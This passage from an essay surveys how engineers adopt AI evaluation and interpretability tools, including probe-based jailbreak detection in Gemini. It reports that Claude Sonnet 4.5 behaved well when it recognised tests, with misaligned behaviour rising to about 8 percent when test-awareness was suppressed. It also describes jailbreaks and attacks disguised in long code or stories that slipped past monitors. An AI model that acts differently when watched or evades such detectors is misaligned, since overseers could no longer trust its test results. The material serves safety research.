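The standard error of the first result is 5.7 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from 69 to 91 percent. If the two results are independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from the second prompt being 9 points worse to it being 21 points better. The engineer would need about 600 requests for each prompt to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 80 to 86 percent. Testing both prompts on the same requests usually reduces that number, because a hard request then counts against both.

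Repeated runs reduce the margin of error only up to a point. Suppose the agent always decides half of the shop's requests correctly and gets each of the others right 60 percent of the time. Running all 50 requests ten times would shrink the margin of error from 11 points to about 6.3. Even a thousand runs would leave it at 5.5, because the 50 requests may not be typical.

Some tools leave these calculations to the engineer. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper introducing a competing tool, lists the popular evaluation tool DeepEval as not supporting confidence intervals.

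### Product evaluation and safety evaluation

The refund example is a product evaluation, a repeatable test of whether an AI system does its intended task well. A safety evaluation is a repeatable test for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour. It might test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, or whether an agent lies to its user to finish a task.

Rare failures make safety evaluation harder. If an agent behaves well in all 50 runs, its true failure rate could still be almost 6 percent. With 95 percent confidence, n runs without a failure rule out only rates above about 3/n. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, an engineer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. Safety evaluators can look for failures with prompts designed to provoke them, but the result doesn't show how often the system would fail in ordinary use.

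Different people also tend to do the two kinds of work. Most engineers who build AI products use models that another company trained. The companies that train the most capable models do much of the published safety evaluation, and they mostly test the models rather than the products other people build with them.

### How many teams evaluate their products

LangChain, which sells evaluation software, surveyed 1,340 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering* report. Of these, 52 percent said their organisations ran evaluations on a test set, 37 percent said they evaluated agents in live use, and 89 percent said they recorded what their agents did. Such records help an engineer debug a failure the same day, whereas somebody has to build a test set before it is useful. Even among respondents with agents already in use, 23 percent did no evaluation.

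Academic studies suggest that test sets are less common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) includes case studies of 20 agents, and 15 of the teams had no set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on users' feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests. Some teams in regulated fields had spent months collecting and labelling data for a test set. Feedback can be slow, since a mistake by an AI agent that handles insurance may come to light only through a financial loss or a delay for a patient.

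Large companies have similar problems. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study at Microsoft with 332 survey responses. Manual testing took up 77 percent of the effort, and only 36 percent had proper evaluation mechanisms.

The questions and respondents differed between these sources, so they can't give one reliable figure. Together they suggest that between a quarter and a half of teams have a systematic way to evaluate their products.

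Evaluation results don't always help engineers improve a product. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on AI products, mostly with models from other companies. Many relied on "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and judges whether the answers seem right. Others collected data but couldn't turn it into improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the model, or the system that looks up information for the model. Static analysis results are easier to act on because a warning usually identifies the faulty line.

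### What the tests in open source agents cover

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of tests from 439 applications and 39 frameworks (code packages for building agents). Only about 1 percent of the tests checked prompts, and about 5 percent checked the model's part of the system. In the applications, 39 percent of tests checked predictable components such as tools and databases, and 1.1 percent used DeepEval. None of the frameworks' tests used DeepEval.

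Neglecting prompts is risky because the company that supplies a model can update it without warning, which may break prompts that used to work. But these figures probably understate how much developers evaluate, because one test function could run a prompt on 500 examples and still count as one test, and developers may keep evaluations outside their ordinary tests. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) looked for any sign of evaluation in 157 open source agent projects and found benchmarks, evaluation scripts or similar material in half of them.

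Cost may discourage developers from running evaluations with every change. An ordinary test takes milliseconds and costs so little that an engineer would hardly notice, but an AI judge has to process both the task and the answer. Hasan and colleagues cite a price of nearly $79 per 1,000 judgements for one advanced model. At that price, scoring 600 refund decisions would cost about $47, and doing so for 20 changes a day would cost about $950 a day. Cheaper judges exist, and prices change quickly.

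Cost and unpredictable output can't explain all of the neglect. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied the code that handles a model's output in ten popular agents. This code is ordinary software, and developers can test it by feeding it prepared replies. On average, the projects' tests ran 44 percent of its lines and caught 34 percent of the faults the researchers planted. The best project caught 71 percent and the worst 4 percent. They then built a tool to generate better tests, and those tests found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown.

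Dai and colleagues found security or safety tests in 60 percent of the projects, which is more than one might expect. Some checked that an agent couldn't visit a forbidden website or that it removed passwords from its output. Only 5 percent of projects had tests for attacks such as jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its rules, or prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to take control of the agent. Dai and colleagues recorded whether tests existed, so these percentages don't measure how good the tests were.

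The decision rule may explain the difference. An agent that leaks its user's password has failed as a product, and the user is likely to complain. Prompt injection can hurt the same user, but it requires an attacker, so a developer may never see it happen.

### Model cards and the reward for writing them

Developers can publish evaluation results in a model card, a document that describes how they trained a model, how well it works and where it fails. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the models on the sharing site Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 43 percent of the 74,970 models had cards, but those models received 90 percent of the downloads. The table shows how many of the 32,111 cards contained each section.

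| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Citation | 14% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built their models and left out how well the models worked and where they failed. Software automatically wrote 85 percent of the few sections on environmental impact, so those sections resulted more from software defaults than from developers' choices.

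Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card benefits the model's developer. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, and used 92 similar models as a control group.

In one batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 48 percent), while the control group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent in the control group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but the holiday also fell within the three weeks after they added cards to the smaller batch. Across all 42 models the average rise was about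 12 percent, but that figure is doubtful because the two batches gave such different results.

If the effect is real, it is well worth 40 minutes of work, and many developers are missing an easy benefit. But the experiment added whole cards, including instructions for using the model, so it can't show whether users reward a developer for admitting a model's limitations. The section on limitations matters most for safety, and an experiment that added only that section could test whether they do.

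More recently, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined public information about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. For 25 of them, the developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, had also found limited safety information a year earlier, though they chose agents by different rules.

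Companies may run tests without publishing the results, and the law now requires the largest developers to disclose more. Developers had published scores on tests of ability for only 9 of the 30 agents, so at least 16 agents had no published results for either safety or ability. But for all but five agents, developers had documented that they met some compliance standard, such as one for information security. Business customers often ask for this documentation before they buy, so a company without it can lose sales.

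### Shared tools for evaluation

Much of the work in an evaluation is the same whatever the topic. Somebody has to connect to the model, give an agent a sealed-off computer to work on, run hundreds of tasks and keep the logs. Inspect, a free tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, does this work, so users mainly supply the tasks and the scorer. According to the OECD's *Inspect*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, users can also reuse parts of one evaluation in another.

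The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Inspect has had more than 240 contributors since its release in May 2024, and that a companion project offers over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and gave up its own software. It said Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR has also built its evaluation platform on Inspect.

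The institute naturally chose success stories about its own tool. Still, dropping working software after a trial is better evidence than a survey answer, and it fits Rogers's account of trialability. Both organisations evaluate AI systems for a living, so faster evaluation is an engineering benefit for them. An engineer at a shop with an AI agent that handles refunds would save the same effort on each evaluation but may have much less reason to run one.

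EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, makes an older tool, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. It runs standard academic tests on many models, so researchers don't have to program each test again and can compare scores more easily. Hugging Face used it for a public leaderboard of freely available models. A leaderboard makes results easy for other developers to see, and a high rank attracts users. Most of the tests measured knowledge and reasoning, so the leaderboard mainly rewarded more capable models.

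Anthropic released Petri, a tool for safety evaluation, in 2025. A researcher describes a situation, and an AI agent plays the users and tools in a long conversation with the model under test. Petri then scores the model's behaviour for problems such as deception. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea about a model with "only minutes of hands-on effort". Writing and reading such conversations by hand would take far longer, so Petri lowers c a great deal.

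Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has also used it. Petri 2.0 added 70 scenarios and made them more realistic, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently. In May 2026 Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose founder created Inspect. The handover may make rival companies more willing to use Petri.

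### Fairness toolkits and checklists

Engineers have had free fairness toolkits since before today's chatbots. These toolkits measure whether a system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others. Most of the harm from such mistakes falls on people outside the company that builds the system. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. Researchers had concentrated on algorithms that reduce bias, but practitioners often wanted help collecting better data. Many also lacked the information about people's race or sex that they needed to measure bias.

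For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched practitioners try out fairness toolkits. They concluded that the toolkits should do more to help users fit an analysis to their own product and discuss the results with colleagues. A toolkit can calculate the difference in error rates between two groups within seconds, but the team still has to decide which groups matter and how large a difference is acceptable.

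A checklist can prompt a team to have that discussion. Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed one with 48 practitioners for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They found that work on fairness often depended on a few committed individuals, and that pressure to release products quickly got in their way. They thought a checklist could give these people more authority, but warned that teams might misuse one that didn't suit their work. Individuals need their employer's support to keep such a practice going, as with the software methodologies discussed earlier.

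### The case against heavy evaluation

Some practitioners think that teams should spend little time on formal evaluation. According to LangWatch's *Are evals dead?*, their main examples are Claude Code and many other coding agents, which supposedly have no written evaluations. LangWatch, which sells evaluation software, replies that most people aren't building coding agents. That is a reasonable reply because a coding agent's developers can use it all day and quickly find out whether its code compiles and passes its tests. Few developers of an AI agent for insurance claims process claims themselves, so most can't test it through their own daily work.

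A second argument is that a week spent on a test set can't be spent on a feature, and users of a low-stakes product whose mistakes are easy to undo may prefer the feature. Van der Maden and colleagues also defend vibe checks as a necessary response to unpredictable output. For example, Google's NotebookLM team found ordinary rating scales inadequate for evaluating whether AI-written podcasts were entertaining.

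Hamel Husain, who teaches a paid course on evaluation, compares it to debugging, a normal part of development that nobody budgets for separately. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that error analysis and evaluation took 60 to 80 percent of the development time on his projects. Most of that time goes into reading the system's failures, so Husain and the critics may disagree less than they seem to. *The Return of the Eval* similarly argues that a team can do little if it knows only that an agent is "flaky", but can fix the agent if it knows that it picks the wrong tool whenever a request is ambiguous.

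The same article describes a fault at Anthropic that, at its peak, degraded 16 percent of requests to one Claude model. The fault lasted for weeks because the company's evaluations didn't measure what users were noticing. Complaints from the company's many users didn't lead to a quick fix either, which weakens any argument critics might make from this case that evaluations give false confidence.

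The critics' arguments are fairly strong for products whose failures are frequent, visible and easy to undo. They are much weaker when failures are rare or hurt people who never use the product, because the team won't discover such failures by trying the product or waiting for complaints.

### Which evaluations engineers have reason to adopt

One might expect product evaluation to spread voluntarily, but safety evaluation mostly not to. The table compares them on the conditions that mattered for the spread of other safety practices.

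| Condition | Product evaluation | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in daily work | Finds failures that lose customers, though often not their causes | Seldom improves the product |
| Fit with existing work | Quick to repeat, but a test set can take months to build | Often a separate task for specialists |
| False alarms | Tolerable if failures are common | Can outnumber real failures many times over |
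| Visibility to colleagues | A rising score is easy to see | The best result is that nothing happens |
| Who bears the loss | Largely the company, through lost sales | Often users or strangers |

The difference in false alarms has the same cause as in static analysis. When failures are rare, most warnings are false, even from an accurate judge.

The hypothesis still only partly fits the evidence. Product evaluation has clear advantages, yet half or more of teams may have no systematic way to do it. The work of building a test set and the difficulty of acting on results are probably important reasons. Tools such as Inspect reduce the amount of programming, but an engineer still has to decide what counts as a good answer for a particular product.

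Safety evaluation is also more common in some areas than the hypothesis predicts. Dai and colleagues found that developers often test for failures that would hurt their own users. Developers may soon have more of these failures to test for, because an agent that can change data might delete a customer's records, which would make it both unsafe and a bad product. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report*, a survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners, found that 89 percent of teams using agents let them change data, up from 52 percent a year earlier.

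Some companies and institutes also employ specialists who routinely run safety evaluations, much as Facebook's security engineers worked through warnings that ordinary developers would have ignored. These specialists adopt tools voluntarily, but an employer or a government first decided to pay for their work. Engineers have the least reason to run a safety evaluation when their product could hurt people who aren't its customers, because they wouldn't learn of the harm through complaints or lost sales.

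## Interpretability tools in the hands of engineers

Engineers who evaluate an AI system often learn that it fails without learning why. Interpretability, a set of methods for explaining a model's behaviour, might give them the reason. Engineers have used one family of these methods, feature attribution, for years, mostly on fairly small models. So far, mainly specialists use two others, probes and sparse autoencoders, which examine the internal computations of large language models.

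### Feature attribution

Feature attribution assigns each input a score for how much it contributed to one of a model's predictions. Suppose a bank's model estimates that an average applicant has a 60 percent chance of repaying a loan. For one applicant, the estimate is 80 percent based on income alone, 50 percent based on existing debts alone, and 75 percent based on both.

The effect of income depends on what the model already takes into account. Income raises the estimate by 20 points if it is added first, and by 25 points if it is added after the debts. The average, 22.5 points, is income's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The debts have a Shapley value of −7.5 points. The two values add up to the 15-point difference between this applicant's estimate and the average applicant's.

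SHAP, a popular free tool, calculates how much each input contributed to a model's output. It often uses approximations, because an exact calculation generally has to cover every combination of inputs. Two inputs have 4 combinations, but 60 have more than a billion billion. LIME, a rival tool, changes the input slightly many times and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. For images, engineers often calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output and display the result as a heatmap. A basic heatmap takes about as much computing as running the model a few times.

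### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as harmful intent, from a model's internal activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each stage of processing it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results for each token, and averages over the tokens:

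score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, and w is the list of weights. The probe flags the text if

σ(score + b) > τ

where b is a constant, τ is a threshold, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose each token had only two activations, the weights were 2 and −1, and b was −1. If a prompt has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (2, 1), their scores are 2 and 3, which average 2.5. Adding b gives 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the probe flags the prompt.

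To train a probe, an engineer collects labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts and has a computer adjust w and b to fit the labels. Running the probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. But the engineer needs access to those activations and has to know in advance what to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It splits activations into many candidate features, in the hope that each one corresponds to something a person can understand. One part, the encoder, calculates how strongly each feature is present and sets most of them to zero. Another part, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the few features that remain. Training minimises

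‖x − x̂‖² + λ·k

where x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt one, k is the number of active features, and λ sets how heavily to penalise extra features. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what it might mean. One feature might respond to question marks, for example.

Training the autoencoder takes the most computation and requires activations from a great deal of text. Running it takes less. For a model with 9 billion parameters and about 3,600 activations per token, an encoder with 131,000 features needs about 470 million multiplications per token, roughly 5 percent of what the model needs. A linear probe needs only 3,600.

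### Explanations mainly served engineers

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Feature attribution was the most common technique. Machine-learning engineers used it most, to debug models and check them before release. Organisations seldom showed the explanations to the people affected by a model's decisions.

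Engineers at a company that analysed video of drivers' faces used heatmaps to check that a smile detector relied on the mouth. They found that a detector for raised cheeks also relied on the mouth, presumably because people raise their cheeks when they smile. The heatmaps had revealed a real fault, but the engineers couldn't find a useful way to combine them across 100 million video frames.

The decision rule predicts this pattern, because debugging saves the engineer time, while explaining a refused loan mostly helps the applicant. But some use wasn't voluntary. Financial regulation required banks to audit their models, and executives elsewhere promoted explanations, which sometimes became a formality. Most of the organisations using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably keener on explanations than most organisations.

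A firm that explained credit models for banks found that LIME's explanations often didn't fit human intuition, unlike Shapley values. LIME's results can vary with random sampling, which was some reason to distrust them. But it is risky to choose a debugging tool because it agrees with intuition, since the most valuable explanation may be one nobody expected.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts too much

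In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use interpretability tools to find common problems. They gave 11 participants a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. To create one of six problems, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only four participants noticed something wrong. Another saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

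Participants found between two and three of the six problems on average. They did best on a question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work, which they could answer without the tool. The researchers had planted four faults in the data, and participants found them in only 11 of 44 attempts. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people. Fewer than 6 percent could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant. Some respondents saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to deploy it as people who saw the correct charts. About two-thirds of all respondents leaned toward deploying it.

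Seeing others use a tool can help it spread, as in the survey of security tools, but in this study it also discouraged some people from checking whether they understood the output. One participant assumed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

Kaur and colleagues had no comparison group without a tool, so their results don't show that the tools made anyone's judgement worse. Engineers might also do better with data they know well. The choice of tool also mattered. About half of the respondents used a generalised additive model, which is easier to read because it adds up a separate curve for each input. These respondents understood their charts better than SHAP users did, and their model predicted incomes just as accurately, so in this case the more understandable model had no alignment tax in performance.

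### Whether explanations reveal unknown faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did include a comparison group in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Some of the models relied on an irrelevant signal in the image, such as a tag. The table shows the median recommendations for these faulty models, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

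| What participants saw | Not warned about the signal | Warned about the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more hesitant, but a rating of 3 is neutral. Participants rejected a faulty model only if they had a warning and could see how much the model relied on the suspicious signal. Explanations are much less help to an engineer who hasn't thought of the fault.

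Heatmaps also raised false alarms in a separate test with X-rays. They highlighted a hospital tag even when the model didn't rely on it, which could send an engineer looking for a fault that doesn't exist. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure to argue, more optimistically, that some methods may detect unknown faults.

Explanations have also had mixed results with people who use a model's predictions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes research in which individual explanations helped no more than showing the model's confidence. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments in which showing similar past cases improved people's decisions but highlighting important inputs did not.

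Nevertheless, the review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that practitioners have used explanation toolkits more in their daily work since 2023 and have customised SHAP and LIME for their own needs. Ready-made toolkits save them from programming everything themselves.

Many users are still dissatisfied. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 of 15 experts had used SHAP and 7 had used LIME, but only 4 said their methods met their goals. Some avoid the problem by choosing models that are understandable by design. Of 43 researchers and practitioners surveyed for *Position* (2026), 18 used such models, and 9 of them used nothing else. Both samples are small.

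Large language models are harder to explain because a prompt may contain thousands of tokens and the answer consists of many predictions. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) adapts feature attribution to models that write and summarise code. In its evaluation, 37 practitioners judged examples of the results. Such judgements are weak evidence that a tool finds faults, since the data scientists in the census study were confident in charts they had misread.

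### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than simpler methods at a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts. Some of the prompts used jailbreaks that the probes hadn't seen in training. The team expected autoencoder features to handle these better because the features might capture the idea of harm and ignore accidental patterns.

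They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A linear probe on the original activations scored about 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse. Probes that used up to 50 features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but did worse than the linear probe on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

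Part of the reason is that the autoencoder discards information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations had an AUROC on new prompts 0.04 to 0.05 lower than one trained on the originals. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that autoencoders had no clear advantage over simple methods.

The autoencoders did help the team debug its data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, and one of the features that best separated them from the harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers removed such differences, which probably improved the linear probe too. They doubted they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, although Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar faults.

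Google DeepMind's team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, which was a reasonable response to several disappointing results. But the test involved detecting harmful intent, a task for which researchers can collect labels. Sparse autoencoders are attractive mainly because they might reveal something nobody thought to label, and the test measured that only incidentally.

### Probes in Gemini

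Google now uses probes in the public version of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every prompt instead could double the cost of running the service if that model is as capable as Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes what it took to make probes good enough to deploy.

A simple linear probe missed 99 percent of attacks that hid a harmful request in hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, because the request hardly changed the prompt's average score. Using the highest score instead caught nearly all of these attacks, but also flagged about 14 percent of harmless long prompts, because a long prompt gives the probe more chances to make a mistake. The researchers settled on a probe that calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest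 average.

The table compares it with the simple probe and with two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash Lite. Lower is better in every column.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 99.1% | 70.5% | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
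| Flash Lite | 55.4% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Flash | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

The overall error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure, the selected probe beat Flash Lite but not Flash, though Flash cost more than 10,000 times as much. The researchers also let the probe decide clear cases and passed uncertain ones to Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the difference in error could easily be due to chance.

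A false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent means 7,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts, which could far outnumber real attacks. But a second model can check the doubtful cases without taking up anyone's time.

Determined attackers are a bigger problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42 percent of them and Flash missed 21 percent.

Building these probes also took much more work than running them. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points, and training a probe directly on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Some of this work may become easier, since AlphaEvolve, Google's AI system for improving programs, found a probe design that did about as well as the researchers' own.

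### An audit before release

According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent when Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction during the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

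Interpretability exposed more bad behaviour than ordinary testing did. But changing activations can have side effects, so some of the 8 percent may not reflect how the model would behave outside a test. Google DeepMind considers ruling out this possibility a core difficulty. More realistic tests, like those in Petri 2.0, avoid the problem, but they may become harder to build as models get better at detecting them. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple steering method here.

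Interpretability can also help companies build better products. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes how two researchers in 2013 used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that beat the previous best on a standard benchmark. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* argues that such tools could let companies design AI systems deliberately instead of accepting powerful but unreliable ones. This is weaker evidence than the cost savings at Google, because Goodfire is an interpretability company and is describing a hope.

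### How to judge interpretability research

Google DeepMind's team concluded that interpretability researchers should test their work on practical tasks, starting with the simplest method and moving to complicated ones only if it fails. It regretted spending much of 2024 improving autoencoders on measures such as how accurately they rebuilt activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows why such measures can mislead. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

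Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious aim of fully understanding how neural networks work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Understanding might matter most for questions that behaviour can't settle, such as whether a model is pretending to be aligned. It is also more likely to carry over to future models, whereas an engineer who doesn't know why a method works can't predict when it will stop working.

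Gao also argues that ambitious interpretability work is making measurable progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team did this by training new models designed to be easier to understand, and it is still far from explaining models like Gemini or Claude.

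One reader objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that explanations are hard to test because other parts of a model can compensate when researchers switch one off. Another defended the ambitious approach because training a model to avoid a detector's warnings may teach it to hide the problem. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that demanding a practical benefit within ten years might prevent important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of their theories. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position, agreeing that research needs grounding in real behaviour and data but finding both approaches incomplete.

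The disagreement depends largely on how much future models differ from current ones. If today's probes keep working with moderate changes, practical research will probably achieve more per year of effort. If models learn to hide what the probes detect, slower work on understanding the models becomes much more valuable. Engineers with a product to release have little reason to wait for that work, so an employer or a research funder has to pay for it.

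### Which engineers can use these tools

The table judges the three families on the same conditions as product and safety evaluation.

| Condition | Feature attribution | Probes | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in daily work | Can confirm a suspected fault, but often misses unknown ones | Detect a known problem cheaply | Help explore data, but often lose to simpler methods |
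| Fit with existing work | Good for models that use tables of data | Good once trained, if the engineer can read activations | Poor without specialists and a trained autoencoder |
| False alarms | Can highlight inputs the model ignores | Measurable, and a second model can check them | Hard to judge when nobody knows the true features |
| Visibility to colleagues | Charts are easy to share and to misread | Costs and error rates are easy to compare | Interesting features are easy to show, but their value isn't |
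| Who bears the loss | Often the people the model judges | Largely the victims of misuse, partly the company | Depends on the fault |

Feature attribution is the only one of the three that ordinary engineers have widely adopted voluntarily. It is free, works with models they already have, and helps with debugging. Its weakness is that people can adopt it without learning to interpret its results.

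Probes have a strong engineering benefit for a company that would otherwise pay to have a language model check every prompt. But engineers who use another company's model through an online service usually can't train a probe on it because they can't get its activations. They can train one on a model they download and run themselves, if they can collect good examples of what they want to detect.

Many product engineers will therefore get probes by default, because the company that supplies their model runs them on all its traffic. This spreads the practice to people who have never heard of it, much as web hosts spread encryption. The supplier also decides which harms to look for and how many false alarms to accept. A shop whose AI agent handles refunds may benefit from a probe for cyberattacks, but it can't count on the supplier to build one for unfair refund decisions.

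Sparse autoencoders and steering remain mostly tools for specialists. The researchers who audited Claude had access to its internals, the skill to change them, and an employer that paid them to look for problems. Ordinary engineers usually have none of these, and they benefited from the audit only through the model Anthropic released.

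## Whether the practices that spread are the ones safety needs

Google adopted probes for Gemini because they cost far less than a second language model, and engineers took up heatmaps because they help with debugging. These are sensible reasons to use a tool, but they have little to do with which dangers are worst. If engineers mostly adopt the safety practices that help them work, the most common practices may not be the ones that prevent the most harm.

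### The case for relying on engineering benefit

Some alignment researchers think that engineering benefit is the most dependable way to spread safety practices in AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Companies will keep building more capable AI, because it makes money and their competitors will build it if they don't.
2. Some methods that make an AI system safer also make it more useful, so their alignment tax is negative.
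3. Companies will adopt such methods even if they don't care about safety, because a company without them would fall behind.
4. Researchers and governments should therefore look for more of these methods and pay to develop them.

The first step is easy to accept. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to research topics that serve both aims, adds that many researchers enjoy seeing a model do something new.

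The evidence for the second and third steps comes mainly from training on human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and the leading AI companies all adopted it. In 2022 Anthropic reported that this training made its small models worse at other tasks but left its larger models as good as before or better.

Supporters cite solar power in support of the fourth step. The price of solar panels fell from about $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, partly because governments paid for research, and many people now buy them because they are cheap. But a solar panel produces clean electricity whatever the buyer's motive, whereas a company that adopts an alignment method to improve its product may keep only the part that improves the product.

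### Whether the examples reduce the dangers

The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the methods companies adopt for profit also reduce the dangers that matter most. Alignment researchers worry that someone will use AI to make a weapon, and that an advanced system will hide its aims and act against people's interests.

Training on human feedback helps prevent misuse. Models trained this way usually refuse to explain how to make anthrax, though jailbreaks can get past the refusals. The training does much less about a system that hides its aims, because it rewards behaviour that looks good to the people judging it.

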